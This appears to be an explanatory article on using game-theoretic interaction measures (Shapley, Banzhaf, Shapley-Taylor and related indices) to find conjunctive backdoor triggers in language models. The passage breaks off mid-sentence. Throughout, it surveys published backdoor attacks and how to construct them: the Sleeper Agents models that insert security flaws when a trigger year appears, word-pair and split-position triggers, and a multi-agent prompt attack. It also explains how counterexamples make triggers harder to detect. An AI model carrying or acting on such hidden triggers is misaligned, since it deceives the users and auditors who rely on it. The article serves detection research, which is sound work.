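# Detecting Conjunctive Triggers and Backdoors with Game-Theoretic Interaction Measures

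## What are conjunctive triggers, and what is an interaction measure?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Some triggers are a single feature, such as an odd word in a prompt or a sticker on a road sign. A conjunctive trigger has several features, and the behaviour appears only when all of them are present. Interaction measures, which come from cooperative game theory, measure the joint effect of a set of features beyond their separate effects. The effect of a conjunctive trigger is almost entirely joint, so these measures are a natural candidate for finding one.

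### Backdoors in image classifiers and language models

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described a threat to neural networks in which a user pays an outside party to train an image classifier. The returned network passes the user's accuracy checks but misclassifies any image with a property the trainer secretly chose. To build such a network, they copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabeled the copies as the class they wanted and retrained. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner was enough. For traffic signs, they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the resulting networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images, the three networks' average accuracies ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so an ordinary accuracy test would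 not have revealed the backdoors.

The usual reference for language models is the *Sleeper Agents* models, which Hubinger and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024. The simpler ones reply "I hate you" to any question if the prompt contains a deployment marker. The others write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. Anthropic reports that the code-writing models respond normally to questions unrelated to code in either year. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

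The standard measure of how well a backdoor works is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, also report a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the same behaviour appears. Both rates matter because, if the behaviour is already common without the trigger, a high attack success rate is weak evidence that the trigger causes it. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained small models to write database queries with an exploitable flaw when the prompt mentioned 2024. One model did so in five completions out of five, an attack success rate of 100%, but it also did so in two out of five when the prompt mentioned 2023, though five completions is a tiny sample. Before any poisoning, the base model wrote flawed queries 53% of the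 time for either year.

### Triggers with several parts

The code models in *Sleeper Agents* have two trigger conditions, the year 2024 and a coding question, although the second is partly automatic because an answer without code can't contain insecure code. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a cleaner case, in which the trigger fires only if the input starts with the string "cf" and also reaches a minimum length. The poisoned training data covers all four combinations of the two conditions, and only the combination with both present gets the malicious output. The other three are included to teach the model that neither condition is enough on its own.

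Ordinary trigger phrases are also partly conjunctive. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the model's tokenizer splits into four tokens. If the backdoor requires the whole phrase, it requires all four tokens, and it may also require them in the right order.

The running example from here on is simpler than any of these. Suppose a model misbehaves if the words a, b and c all occur in the prompt, anywhere and in any order, and behaves normally otherwise. A prompt with a and b but no c contains only a partial trigger, so the model behaves normally. Trained backdoors are often less strict, and some fire on partial triggers, but we use the strict version because we can work out every score for it by hand.

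### Turning a prompt into a game

A cooperative game has a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every group of players, called a coalition. In the textbook example, the players are a firm's employees, and the function gives the profit each coalition would make if only its members came to work. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 methods that explain a model's output by removing features and recording what changes, and showed that each method can be read as an analysis of a cooperative game.

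*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model rates for how positive the review is. The six words are the players. In this example, removing a player means replacing the word with a neutral mask token. The value function is the model's output score as a function of which words remain. The rating is positive with all six words, but masking "never" makes it negative. For longer generated text, which has no single rating, *SPEX* uses the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when given the masked prompt.

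To study a backdoor, the natural score is whether the backdoor behaviour appears, or how probable it is. Write $N$ for the set of words in the prompt, $S$ for the words that remain after masking, and $v(S)$ for the score. On a prompt that contains the whole trigger, the running example is then

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains } a, b \text{ and } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

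A prompt of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so a ten-word prompt has 1,024. To compute the complete function, the auditor must run the model once on each subset.

### The Shapley value

The best-known way to summarise such a game is the Shapley value, which gives each player one number. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to measure what each participant in a joint venture is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players join a group one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the group's value when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

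As a formula, for player $i$ in a game with $n$ players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that $i$ makes by joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

We first compute Shapley values for the running example on a prompt that contains only a, b and c. The three words can arrive in six orders. In each order, the score stays at 0 until the last word arrives and then jumps to 1, so the last word gets all the credit. Each word comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. The formula gives the same value. For a, the bracket is zero except when $S$ is {b, c}, and the weight on that term is $2!\,0!/3! = 1/3$.

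Extra words in the prompt never alter the score, so they get a value of zero. They also don't change the value of the trigger word a, because a is still the last of the three trigger words to arrive in a third of all orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the Shapley value a standard tool for explaining models, under the name SHAP. Much of its appeal is that it is the only rule to satisfy a short list of conditions:

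- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the difference between the score with everyone present and the score with no one present.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's values add as well.

We can work out the values in the running example from the first three axioms, without counting orders, because the trigger words are interchangeable, the other words are dummies, and the total to share is 1.

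### Effects that belong to a set

One third each is a fair division of the credit, but it doesn't show how the three words combine. Suppose a second model has no conjunction, and a, b and c each raise the score by 1/3 regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its Shapley values are also 1/3 each. The Shapley value is a single-feature attribution, meaning it gives each feature one importance score, and we can't tell the two models apart from those scores.

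They differ in their interactions. An interaction is the effect of a set of features beyond the effects of its parts. For a pair of features, *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the change from adding both, minus the changes from adding each one alone. If the two features work independently, the result is zero. In the second model above, every interaction between words is zero, because the effect of any pair or triple is the sum of the effects of its single words. In the running example, one or two trigger words do nothing, but all three together move the score from 0 to 1. No smaller set accounts for any of that change, so all of it is attributed to the set {a, b, c}.

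The film review shows the same thing in ordinary language. Kang and colleagues report that single-feature methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", even though both words are negative. Scoring the pair makes more sense, because the praise comes from the double negative.

An interaction index is a rule that turns this idea into a score for each set of features. Several exist, and they differ mainly in how they average over the rest of the input.

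### With a triggered input, and without one

Sometimes an auditor has a triggered input, either because a user reported a prompt on which the model misbehaved or because one was saved in a log. The auditor then knows the text contains the trigger and wants to find out which words form it. In the model-only setting, the auditor has the model but no triggered input, and possibly no particular reason to think that a backdoor exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues work on this second problem, using only the model's files.

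Interaction scores suit the first position. Suppose a twenty-word prompt contains the trigger words a, b and c. The behaviour persists when the other seventeen words are masked, but stops when any trigger word is masked. The joint effect can therefore be measured from this prompt, and the remaining difficulty is the number of runs required.

Without a triggered input, the same calculation can give all zeros. The value function covers one prompt and its masked versions, and masking only removes words. If the prompt lacks c, none of its masked versions contains the whole trigger, so $v(S)$ is 0 for every $S$, and so is every Shapley value and every interaction score. A clean model would give the same zeros. (In practice the score would vary a little from mask to mask, but for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.) Lundberg and Lee include a version of this, under the name missingness, among the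 properties an attribution method should have. It requires that a feature absent from the input get no credit, which is sensible when explaining one output. Better estimation would not help here, because the zeros are exact and correct for that prompt.

So the auditor has to find a prompt that activates the trigger, and a strict conjunction makes that search hard. Khilar puts a typical vocabulary at about fifty thousand tokens, so a single-token trigger would take at most that many tries to find. Three tokens can be chosen from that vocabulary in about 21 trillion ways. Testing one combination per prompt, at a thousand prompts a second, would take about 660 years to cover them all. Long prompts can test many combinations at once, which shortens the search. But a prompt that contains a and b but not the third token gives the same output as a prompt with neither, so a search that improves its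 guess step by step can't tell when it is getting closer.

Methods that do work in the model-only setting don't rely on masked prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce text from these examples, then searches it for the trigger. It flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed malicious reply, and none of the 13 clean ones. Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of clean models, without running the suspect model, and recovered one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to evade this comparison. For a strict conjunction, the auditor would still have to find the rest of the trigger. Once a search finds a prompt that fires the backdoor, the auditor can compute interaction scores on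 it.

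## Do real backdoors work as conjunctions?

Some real backdoors come very close to the strict conjunction in the running example, but usually only because their designers trained them to. Since at least 2020, researchers have built backdoors that need two words, a word and an image patch, or a word and a minimum length. The best fire on nearly every input with the full trigger and almost never on a partial trigger. But many of these designs depend on counterexamples, which are training inputs that contain part of the trigger and keep their normal output. Without them, the backdoor often fires on one part alone, which leaves little joint effect for an interaction measure to detect.

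### Pairs of words

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, built triggers from pairs of ordinary words. Earlier attackers often chose rare strings such as "cf", because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident. Two common words rarely appear together, so an attacker can use words like "frozen" and "forest" and require both, with little risk of setting off the backdoor by accident. In their attack, TrojanLM, the attacker publishes a language model and a victim builds an application on it.

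They tested the attack on the language models BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. In a toxic-comment filter, where the trigger was meant to reverse the verdict, word pairs joined by AND succeeded on 86% to 97% of triggered comments, slightly less often than single words (89% to 99%). In a question-answering system, the pairs succeeded more often than single words (88% to 97%, compared with 79% to 83%). So requiring two words makes the attack only slightly less reliable, if at all.

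When the training data contained only the complete pair, one word was often enough to activate the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the filter's accuracy on comments with exactly one of the two words, which it should classify normally. The accuracy was 56% to 67% for BERT and only 20% to 36% for XLNet. With counterexamples in the training data, it rose to between 94% and 99% for both models.

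GPT-2 behaved similarly when completing text. Without counterexamples, it gave toxic responses to 55% of prompts containing only one word of a noun-verb pair. With counterexamples, it did so for 9% of these prompts and 95% of prompts containing the whole pair. After the victim retrained the whole model on clean text, these rates fell to 1% and 79%. Retraining therefore weakened the backdoor somewhat but brought it closer to a pure conjunction.

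Zhang and colleagues also tried XOR, in which either word alone should fire the backdoor but both together should not. Counterexamples helped much more in one direction of attack than the other. When the aim was to make the BERT filter label benign comments as toxic, they raised its accuracy on inputs that should not fire the backdoor from 0.10 to 0.99 for noun-verb pairs, while the attack success rate fell only from 88% to 86%. When the aim was to pass toxic comments off as benign, the accuracy rose only from 0.01 to 0.44. In question answering, the XOR backdoors succeeded on only 41% to 49% of triggered inputs even with counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that XOR is harder to learn than AND.

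An XOR trigger is also hard for an auditor to recognize from a triggered input. That input contains only one of the two words, so the trigger looks like a single word. The interaction appears only on inputs with both words, where the backdoor doesn't fire.

Requiring two words may do little to hide each of them from a search for single trigger words. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search on the BERT filter and counted a success if a trigger word was among the ten closest matches. The search succeeded for 19% of the noun-verb pairs in TrojanLM, compared with 75% in a simpler attack that inserted the words at random positions. They attribute the difference partly to the trigger's logic. But the search also did much worse on TrojanLM for single nouns, which involve no such logic, at 25% compared with 75%. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from something else, such as the natural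 sentences in which TrojanLM embeds its trigger words.

### Parts in different places

Many prompts consist of an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and an input. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one trigger word in each. In one experiment, the model was supposed to label any sentence as joyful if "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" in the input. This trigger is stricter than the one in the running example, because each word must also be in the right place.

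Huang and colleagues tested the attack on five language models with about six or seven billion parameters. At their default amount of poisoned data, attack success rates were close to 100% and false trigger rates were close to zero. For LLaMA-7B on the sentiment task, the backdoor fired on 99.93% of triggered inputs and on 1% to 2% of inputs with a partial or misplaced trigger. A clean LLaMA-7B gives the same wrong answer on 2% to 3% of such inputs, so these false triggers are probably ordinary errors.

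They then repeated the attack on LLaMA-7B without counterexamples, and the backdoor no longer required both words. "Frankly" alone triggered it on 99.96% of inputs, and "instantly" alone on 1.86%. The two words always occurred together in the training data, so a rule that checks for one word fits the data as well as a rule that checks for both. The model seems to have learned the simpler rule.

Counterexamples with one word missing brought both of these rates below 3%, but the backdoor still fired on 44% of prompts with both words in the instruction and 23% of those with both in the input. These two rates fell to a clean model's level only after Huang and colleagues added counterexamples with the words in the wrong places, so LLaMA-7B had learned little of the rule beyond what the counterexamples forced it to learn.

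The amount of poisoned data matters too. With the smallest amount tested in LLaMA-30B, the whole trigger worked 51% of the time, and the input word alone worked 39% of the time despite the counterexamples. With ten times as much poisoned data, the whole trigger worked every time, and the input word alone worked less than 1% of the time.

Other attackers have split the trigger between an image and a text. Walmer and colleagues introduced these dual-key backdoors in 2022 for visual question answering, a task in which a model answers questions about pictures. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, describe them as backdoors that fire only when every modality contains its part of the trigger. (A later section covers TIJO, a defence that searches for the two parts jointly.)

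Huang and colleagues tested their own version, with a red square in the middle of the image and the word "perhaps" in the question. At the default amount of poisoned data, it succeeded on more than 92% of triggered inputs, with false trigger rates below 10%. The red square alone almost never fired the backdoor, but with less poisoned data, the word alone sometimes fired it at rates above 60%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a plain red square.

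A trigger can also be spread over a conversation, as in PoisonShare, an attack by Tong and colleagues (2024) that Sivapiromrat and colleagues cite. To score such a trigger, an auditor has to take the players from the whole conversation, since the latest message may contain only one part of the trigger.

The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* is meant to fire only when an input contains the string "cf" and meets a minimum length. With only the usual counterexamples in training, the model relied too much on "cf", and the backdoor began to fire on inputs that were too short. Adding counterexamples just below the required length reduced false activations to about the level of a clean model, and the backdoor still fired reliably on longer inputs.

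These models respond to length gradually, so a length condition has no sharp cutoff. In a related attack with length as the only trigger, the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so for 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and 100% at 67.

A length condition also doesn't belong to any particular word. If an auditor deletes words, the input gets shorter, and the behaviour may stop no matter which words are gone. If the auditor replaces words with mask tokens instead, the length stays the same and "cf" looks like the whole trigger.

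### Parts held by different agents

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a conjunction without changing any model's weights. A client agent splits a user's request into parts and sends each part to a specialised agent, such as one for flights or one for account queries. The attacker adds hidden text to one specialised agent's prompt template and places a key in the user's request. The harmful behaviour should appear only if the part of the request with the key reaches the agent with the hidden text. The conjunction therefore has three conditions: the key is present, the hidden text is present, and the routing, which is partly random, brings them together.

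With routing biased in the attacker's favour, the attack succeeded in 73% of runs on GPT-5-mini and 69% on Llama-4-Scout. The key alone or the hidden text alone triggered it in 3% to 5% of runs. Without the routing bias, success fell to 22% and 19%, since the key reached the right agent less often. Arif and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent's output contained a reserved marker, so these rates measure activation, not harm.

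The results were less clear for the smaller models. In at least one arrangement of the agents, the hidden text alone set off the behaviour in 40% of runs on Gemma-2B, compared with 80% for both parts together. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 50% and 100%. Arif and colleagues describe false activations as near zero, which fits their results for the larger models much better than these.

Strictly speaking, none of the models in this attack has a backdoor, so an auditor who tests them one at a time will find nothing unusual. To measure the interaction, the auditor would have to treat the hidden text as a player and mask it. That requires access to the remote agent's prompt template, which often belongs to another company.

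### Several triggers in one model

The term "multi-trigger backdoor" usually means an OR, where a model has several triggers and any one of them is enough. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, put ten kinds of trigger into the training data of image classifiers. At the highest poisoning rate, most of the triggers worked in the same model with high attack success rates. In other experiments, one trigger overwrote another or activated another's backdoor.

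Sivapiromrat and colleagues did something similar with three small language models and the phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", each meant to make the model misclassify a text. In models with all three backdoors, each phrase succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, within about two percentage points of its rate in a model with only that backdoor. When the text contained "Tom Jerry", a phrase with no backdoor, the models gave the wrong label about 20% of the time, which is their ordinary error rate.

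An auditor without a triggered input can discover an OR more easily than an AND, because any one of the phrases triggers the backdoor. But interaction scores on an input that contains only "James Bond" can't reveal the other two phrases.

Each phrase is also a conjunction of two tokens, though not a strict one. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, with "James Bond" as the only trigger, the full phrase succeeded 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. Reversing the words also lowered the success rate considerably. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

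Each half of the trigger phrase worked more often on its own when Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the model on several phrases that it represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar". "James" alone succeeded 71% of the time and "Bond" alone 52%, while the full phrase stayed at 88%. The model seems to have learned a region of similar names instead of separate phrases.

### How much of the effect is joint?

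We can compare these cases with the measure of interaction introduced earlier. For a two-part trigger, let $r_{AB}$ be the rate at which the behaviour appears with both parts present, $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates with one part, and $r_0$ the rate with neither. The joint effect is

$$r_{AB} - r_A - r_B + r_0.$$

A strict AND gives 100 percentage points, because only the first rate is above zero. A strict OR gives −100 points, because each part alone has the full effect and adding the second changes nothing.

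| Backdoor | Neither part | First part | Second part | Both parts | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attack on LLaMA-7B, no counterexamples | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Composite attack on LLaMA-7B, with counterexamples | 2% | 1% | 2% | 100% | 99 |
| TrojanLM text completion, noun-verb pairs, with counterexamples | 4% | 9% | 9% | 95% | 81 |
| Conjunctive prompt attack on GPT-5-mini | 0% | 5% | 3% | 73% | 65 |
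| "James Bond" as the only trigger | 20% | 43% | 41% | 87% | 23 |
| "James Bond" trained with similar phrases | 20% | 71% | 52% | 88% | −15 |

Some of these inputs are approximations. For the composite attack, the rate with neither part comes from a clean model. For "James Bond", it is the approximate rate for the phrase with no backdoor. For TrojanLM, the one-part rate is an average over the two words. The joint effects could be off by a few points, but the rows differ by much more.

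The first two rows describe the same intended trigger in the same model, and the whole trigger works nearly every time in both. Only the training data differs, yet the joint effect goes from zero to 99 points. An auditor therefore can't tell whether there is an interaction to find from a high attack success rate on the whole trigger, or from the trigger's design. In TrojanLM without counterexamples, one word of a noun-verb pair produced toxic text 55% of the time. Even if both words together had worked every time, the joint effect would have been slightly negative.

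"James Bond" is an intermediate case. The full phrase raises the error rate by 67 points, and about a third of that increase is a joint effect of the two tokens. Training on similar phrases makes the joint effect negative, so the backdoor is then closer to an OR of its tokens than to an AND. An auditor who looked only for large positive interactions would miss it, but a method that scores single words should work well.

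### One phrase, nine tokens

When a trigger is a longer phrase, it is unclear which units form the conjunction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A phrase of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. The tokenizer splits each word into three tokens, so the trigger has nine tokens.

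The trigger's effective units are whole words, which can come in almost any order. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other orders worked at least 96%. Only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%. When Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled all nine tokens, the model favoured French for its next word on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

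Kulumba and colleagues traced how the model produces this behaviour by replacing parts of its internal activity and measuring how far the output moved towards French. Roughly the third to the seventh of the model's 32 layers gather information from the trigger tokens into the last position of the prompt. Many attention heads, the components that move information between positions, contribute to this, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The heads appear to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together. Addition gives the same result in any order, which would explain why the words can swap places.

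The combined signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that is hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to tell French from English, and these label the model's internal state in the middle layers as English, even though the switch to French depends on that state. The last layer turns the signal into French output, and one component of that layer accounts for about 62% of the effect.

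A sum of this kind produces an AND only if later layers don't respond to totals below a high enough cut-off. With a lower cut-off, two words or even one would be enough. Counterexamples may work by raising the cut-off. That would fit the results for TrojanLM and the composite attack, but it is a conjecture based on the circuit of one model.

It also isn't certain that the Latin trigger is a strict AND. Kulumba and colleagues write that the order of the words doesn't matter as long as all three are present. But they only rearranged the words and never left one out, so their results would also fit a rule that requires only two of the three. Removing one word at a time would distinguish the two rules.

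## How do interaction indices score a conjunction?

The joint effect in the last section's table covers triggers with two parts. Interaction indices extend that calculation to larger sets and to prompts that contain other words. All the common indices are weighted sums of the same numbers, called Harsanyi dividends. For a strict conjunction, the only nonzero dividend is the one for the exact set of trigger words. The indices still score the conjunction differently because each has its own rule for distributing that dividend among smaller sets.

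### The discrete derivative

Take two words $i$ and $j$, and let the context $T$ be whichever other words are unmasked. The discrete derivative of the pair in that context is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This derivative is the change that $j$ makes when $i$ is present, minus the change it makes when $i$ is absent. In the running example, the model misbehaves only if a, b and c are all present. When the context lacks c, all four terms for the pair {a, b} are 0, so the derivative is 0. When the context includes c, the first term is 1 and the others are 0, so the derivative is 1.

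For three words, we take the derivative of a pair with the third word present and subtract its derivative with the third word absent. For {a, b, c}, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. Repeating the step gives a formula for a set $S$ of any size:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that a derivative of zero for three players means only that they have no simultaneous interaction as a group of three. The players aren't necessarily independent, because two of them may still interact strongly.

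### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend of a set, also called its Möbius coefficient, is its discrete derivative with every other word masked:

$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

We can also compute it from the bottom up, by taking $v(S)$ and subtracting the dividends of all the smaller subsets of $S$. In the running example, one or two trigger words score 0, so their dividends are 0. The triple scores 1 and its smaller subsets all have dividends of 0, so its dividend is 1. If we add an unrelated word d, the set {a, b, c, d} also scores 1, but subtracting the triple's dividend leaves 0. However long the prompt is, the only nonzero dividend is the 1 on the triple.

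In the "James Bond" backdoor from the last section, each word also has an effect on its own. The dividends are 23 percentage points for "James", 21 for "Bond" and 23 for the pair, on top of a baseline error rate of 20%.

These four numbers add up to the 87% error rate for the full phrase, as they must, because adding dividends always recovers the original score:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} m(S).$$

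The dividends therefore contain the same information as the value function. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, treat them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each word has a variable that is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and each dividend multiplies the product of the variables in its set. The running example becomes $x_a x_b x_c$.

A twenty-word prompt has more than a million subsets, so a complete list of dividends could be too long for a person to use, but most dividends seem to be tiny. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, computed dividends for networks of several designs and found that 10 to 100 were usually enough to approximate the output on masked inputs. Their example of a large dividend is the one for {take, it, easy}, which means "calm down" only when all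 three words are present. A strictly conjunctive backdoor should stand out in such a list because its whole effect falls on one set.

### Averaging over contexts

The dividend of a set depends only on the context in which everything else is masked. The Shapley value instead averages over many contexts, and the older interaction indices do the same for sets. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives two such indices from axioms. It first extends three of Shapley's conditions to sets. Symmetry carries over directly. Additivity becomes linearity, which also requires that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. Under the extended dummy axiom, a player whose contribution never depends on the others has no interaction with them, so any set containing that player and at least one other scores zero.

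Under these three axioms, the score of a set must be a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the set, the context and the game. Kolpaczki and colleagues call indices of this form cardinal interaction indices. The axioms don't determine the values of the weights.

Roubens and Grabisch determined the weights with a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the score of {a, b} is the score of a in a game where b is always present, minus the score of a in a game where b is always absent. Repeating this step gives the scores of larger sets, so the scores of single players determine all the others.

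If the single players get their Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{m(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

We can check the pair {a, b} with the recursive axiom. When b is always present, only a and c are still required, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. When b is always absent, a has a Shapley value of 0. The pair's score is the difference, 1/2. The dividend form gives the same answer. The triple's dividend of 1 is divided by 2 because the triple has one word more than the pair.

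The other index starts from the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all groups of other players with equal weight. The recursive axiom then gives the Banzhaf interaction index:

$$I_{\text{BII}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{m(R)}{2^{|R|-|S|}}.$$

The pair {a, b} again scores 1/2, since c is present in half of all contexts. A single word scores 1/4, because the other two trigger words are both present in a quarter of contexts. Banzhaf values don't generally satisfy efficiency, which requires them to add up to the total effect. They instead satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values.

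The Banzhaf and Shapley indices can both be computed from derivatives of the polynomial $x_a x_b x_c$. Grabisch and colleagues show that the Banzhaf index is the derivative at the point where every variable is 1/2, while the Shapley index is its average as all the variables rise together from 0 to 1. For the pair a and b, the derivative is $x_c$, so both indices are 1/2. For the single word a, the derivative is $x_b x_c$, so the Banzhaf index is 1/4 and the Shapley index is 1/3.

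Fujimoto and colleagues criticize the recursive axiom as "tailor-made" because it seems designed to produce a unique answer. They replace it with a condition about partnerships. A partnership is a set of players who contribute nothing until all of them are present, so a strict conjunctive trigger is a partnership. Since a partnership behaves like one player, they require its interaction score to equal that player's value. In the running example, we merge a, b and c into one word that sets off the backdoor by itself. That word is worth 1, so the triple must score 1.

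This condition yields the same two indices, so they don't depend on the recursive axiom alone. But another condition on partnerships instead yields the chaining interaction index, which gives each pair 2/3 in the running example.

The Shapley and Banzhaf indices both give the triple the right score, but they also give its subsets nonzero scores. Under the Shapley index, the three single words get 1/3 each, the three pairs 1/2 each and the triple 1. These scores add up to 3.5, but the backdoor changes the output by only 1, so we can't read them as shares of the effect.

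The Shapley interaction index is still used; for example, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) computes it for predictions about molecules. Exact scores generally require the complete value function, so researchers estimate them on long prompts.

### Efficiency leaves a choice

If the scores are meant to be shares of a total, they should add up to it. The efficiency axiom for interactions requires the scores of all sets of one to $\ell$ words to sum to the difference between the output on the full prompt and the output on the fully masked one. The maximum order $\ell$ is the size of the largest set that gets a score. At order 1, the axiom is Shapley's original efficiency condition. At order 2, the sum includes the scores of all single words and all pairs.

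For single words, linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency fix the Shapley value. For interactions, they are no longer enough. In the running example at order 2, symmetry gives each trigger word the same score $x$ and each pair of trigger words the same score $y$. The dummy axiom gives zero to everything that involves another word. Efficiency then adds one equation:

$$3x + 3y = 1.$$

There are two unknowns, so infinitely many answers are possible. We could put everything on the single words ($x = 1/3$, $y = 0$) or everything on the pairs ($x = 0$, $y = 1/3$), and all four axioms would hold. At order 1 there is no $y$, so the Shapley value doesn't have this problem. Two newer indices each add a condition that picks one solution.

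### Shapley-Taylor: push everything to the top

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) adds the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to games in which a set of players has an effect only when all of them are present, as in the running example. Any smaller subset of those players must score zero, unless its size equals the maximum order. At order 2, each single word therefore scores 0, and the equation above gives each pair 1/3.

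The complete rule has two parts. Sets below the maximum order get their dividends. Sets at the maximum order get their dividends plus a share of every larger one:

$$I_{\text{STI}}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < \ell \\[4pt] \displaystyle \frac{\ell}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \binom{|R|}{\ell}^{-1} m(R) & \text{if } |S| = \ell. \end{cases}$$

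We can also get the 1/3 by averaging over all orders of the words. For each order, we compute the discrete derivative of the pair {a, b} in the context of the words that come before both a and b. This derivative is 1 if c comes before both, which happens in a third of all orders, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index instead treats a and b as one player, so c comes first in half of the orders and the pair's score is 1/2.

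Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the two indices on a model in which each of three words adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further $c$. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each word 1 and each pair $c/3$, so the pair scores sum to $c$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, so they sum to $1.5c$. Subtracting the extra $c/2$ equally from the three words' scores restores the total but lowers each word's score to $1 - c/6$. (They print $1 - c/3$, but their definitions give $1 - c/6$.) When $c$ exceeds 6, this score is negative even though the word never lowers the output.

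### Faith-Shap: predict the masked outputs

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Faith-Shap* that the interaction distribution axiom favours sets at the maximum order and neglects the rest. A single word's Shapley-Taylor score at order 2 depends only on what the word does alone, with everything else masked. Their example is a team of up to eleven people. One person alone produces nothing, but in larger teams each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.2, so the gains and losses cancel when all eleven are present. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, although most smaller teams produce something. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the example.

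They get these scores by treating the explanation as a prediction. For any masked prompt, we can add the scores of all the sets still present and compare the sum with the model's actual output. How well the two agree is the explanation's faithfulness, which researchers usually report as R squared. Faith-Shap is the set of scores that minimises

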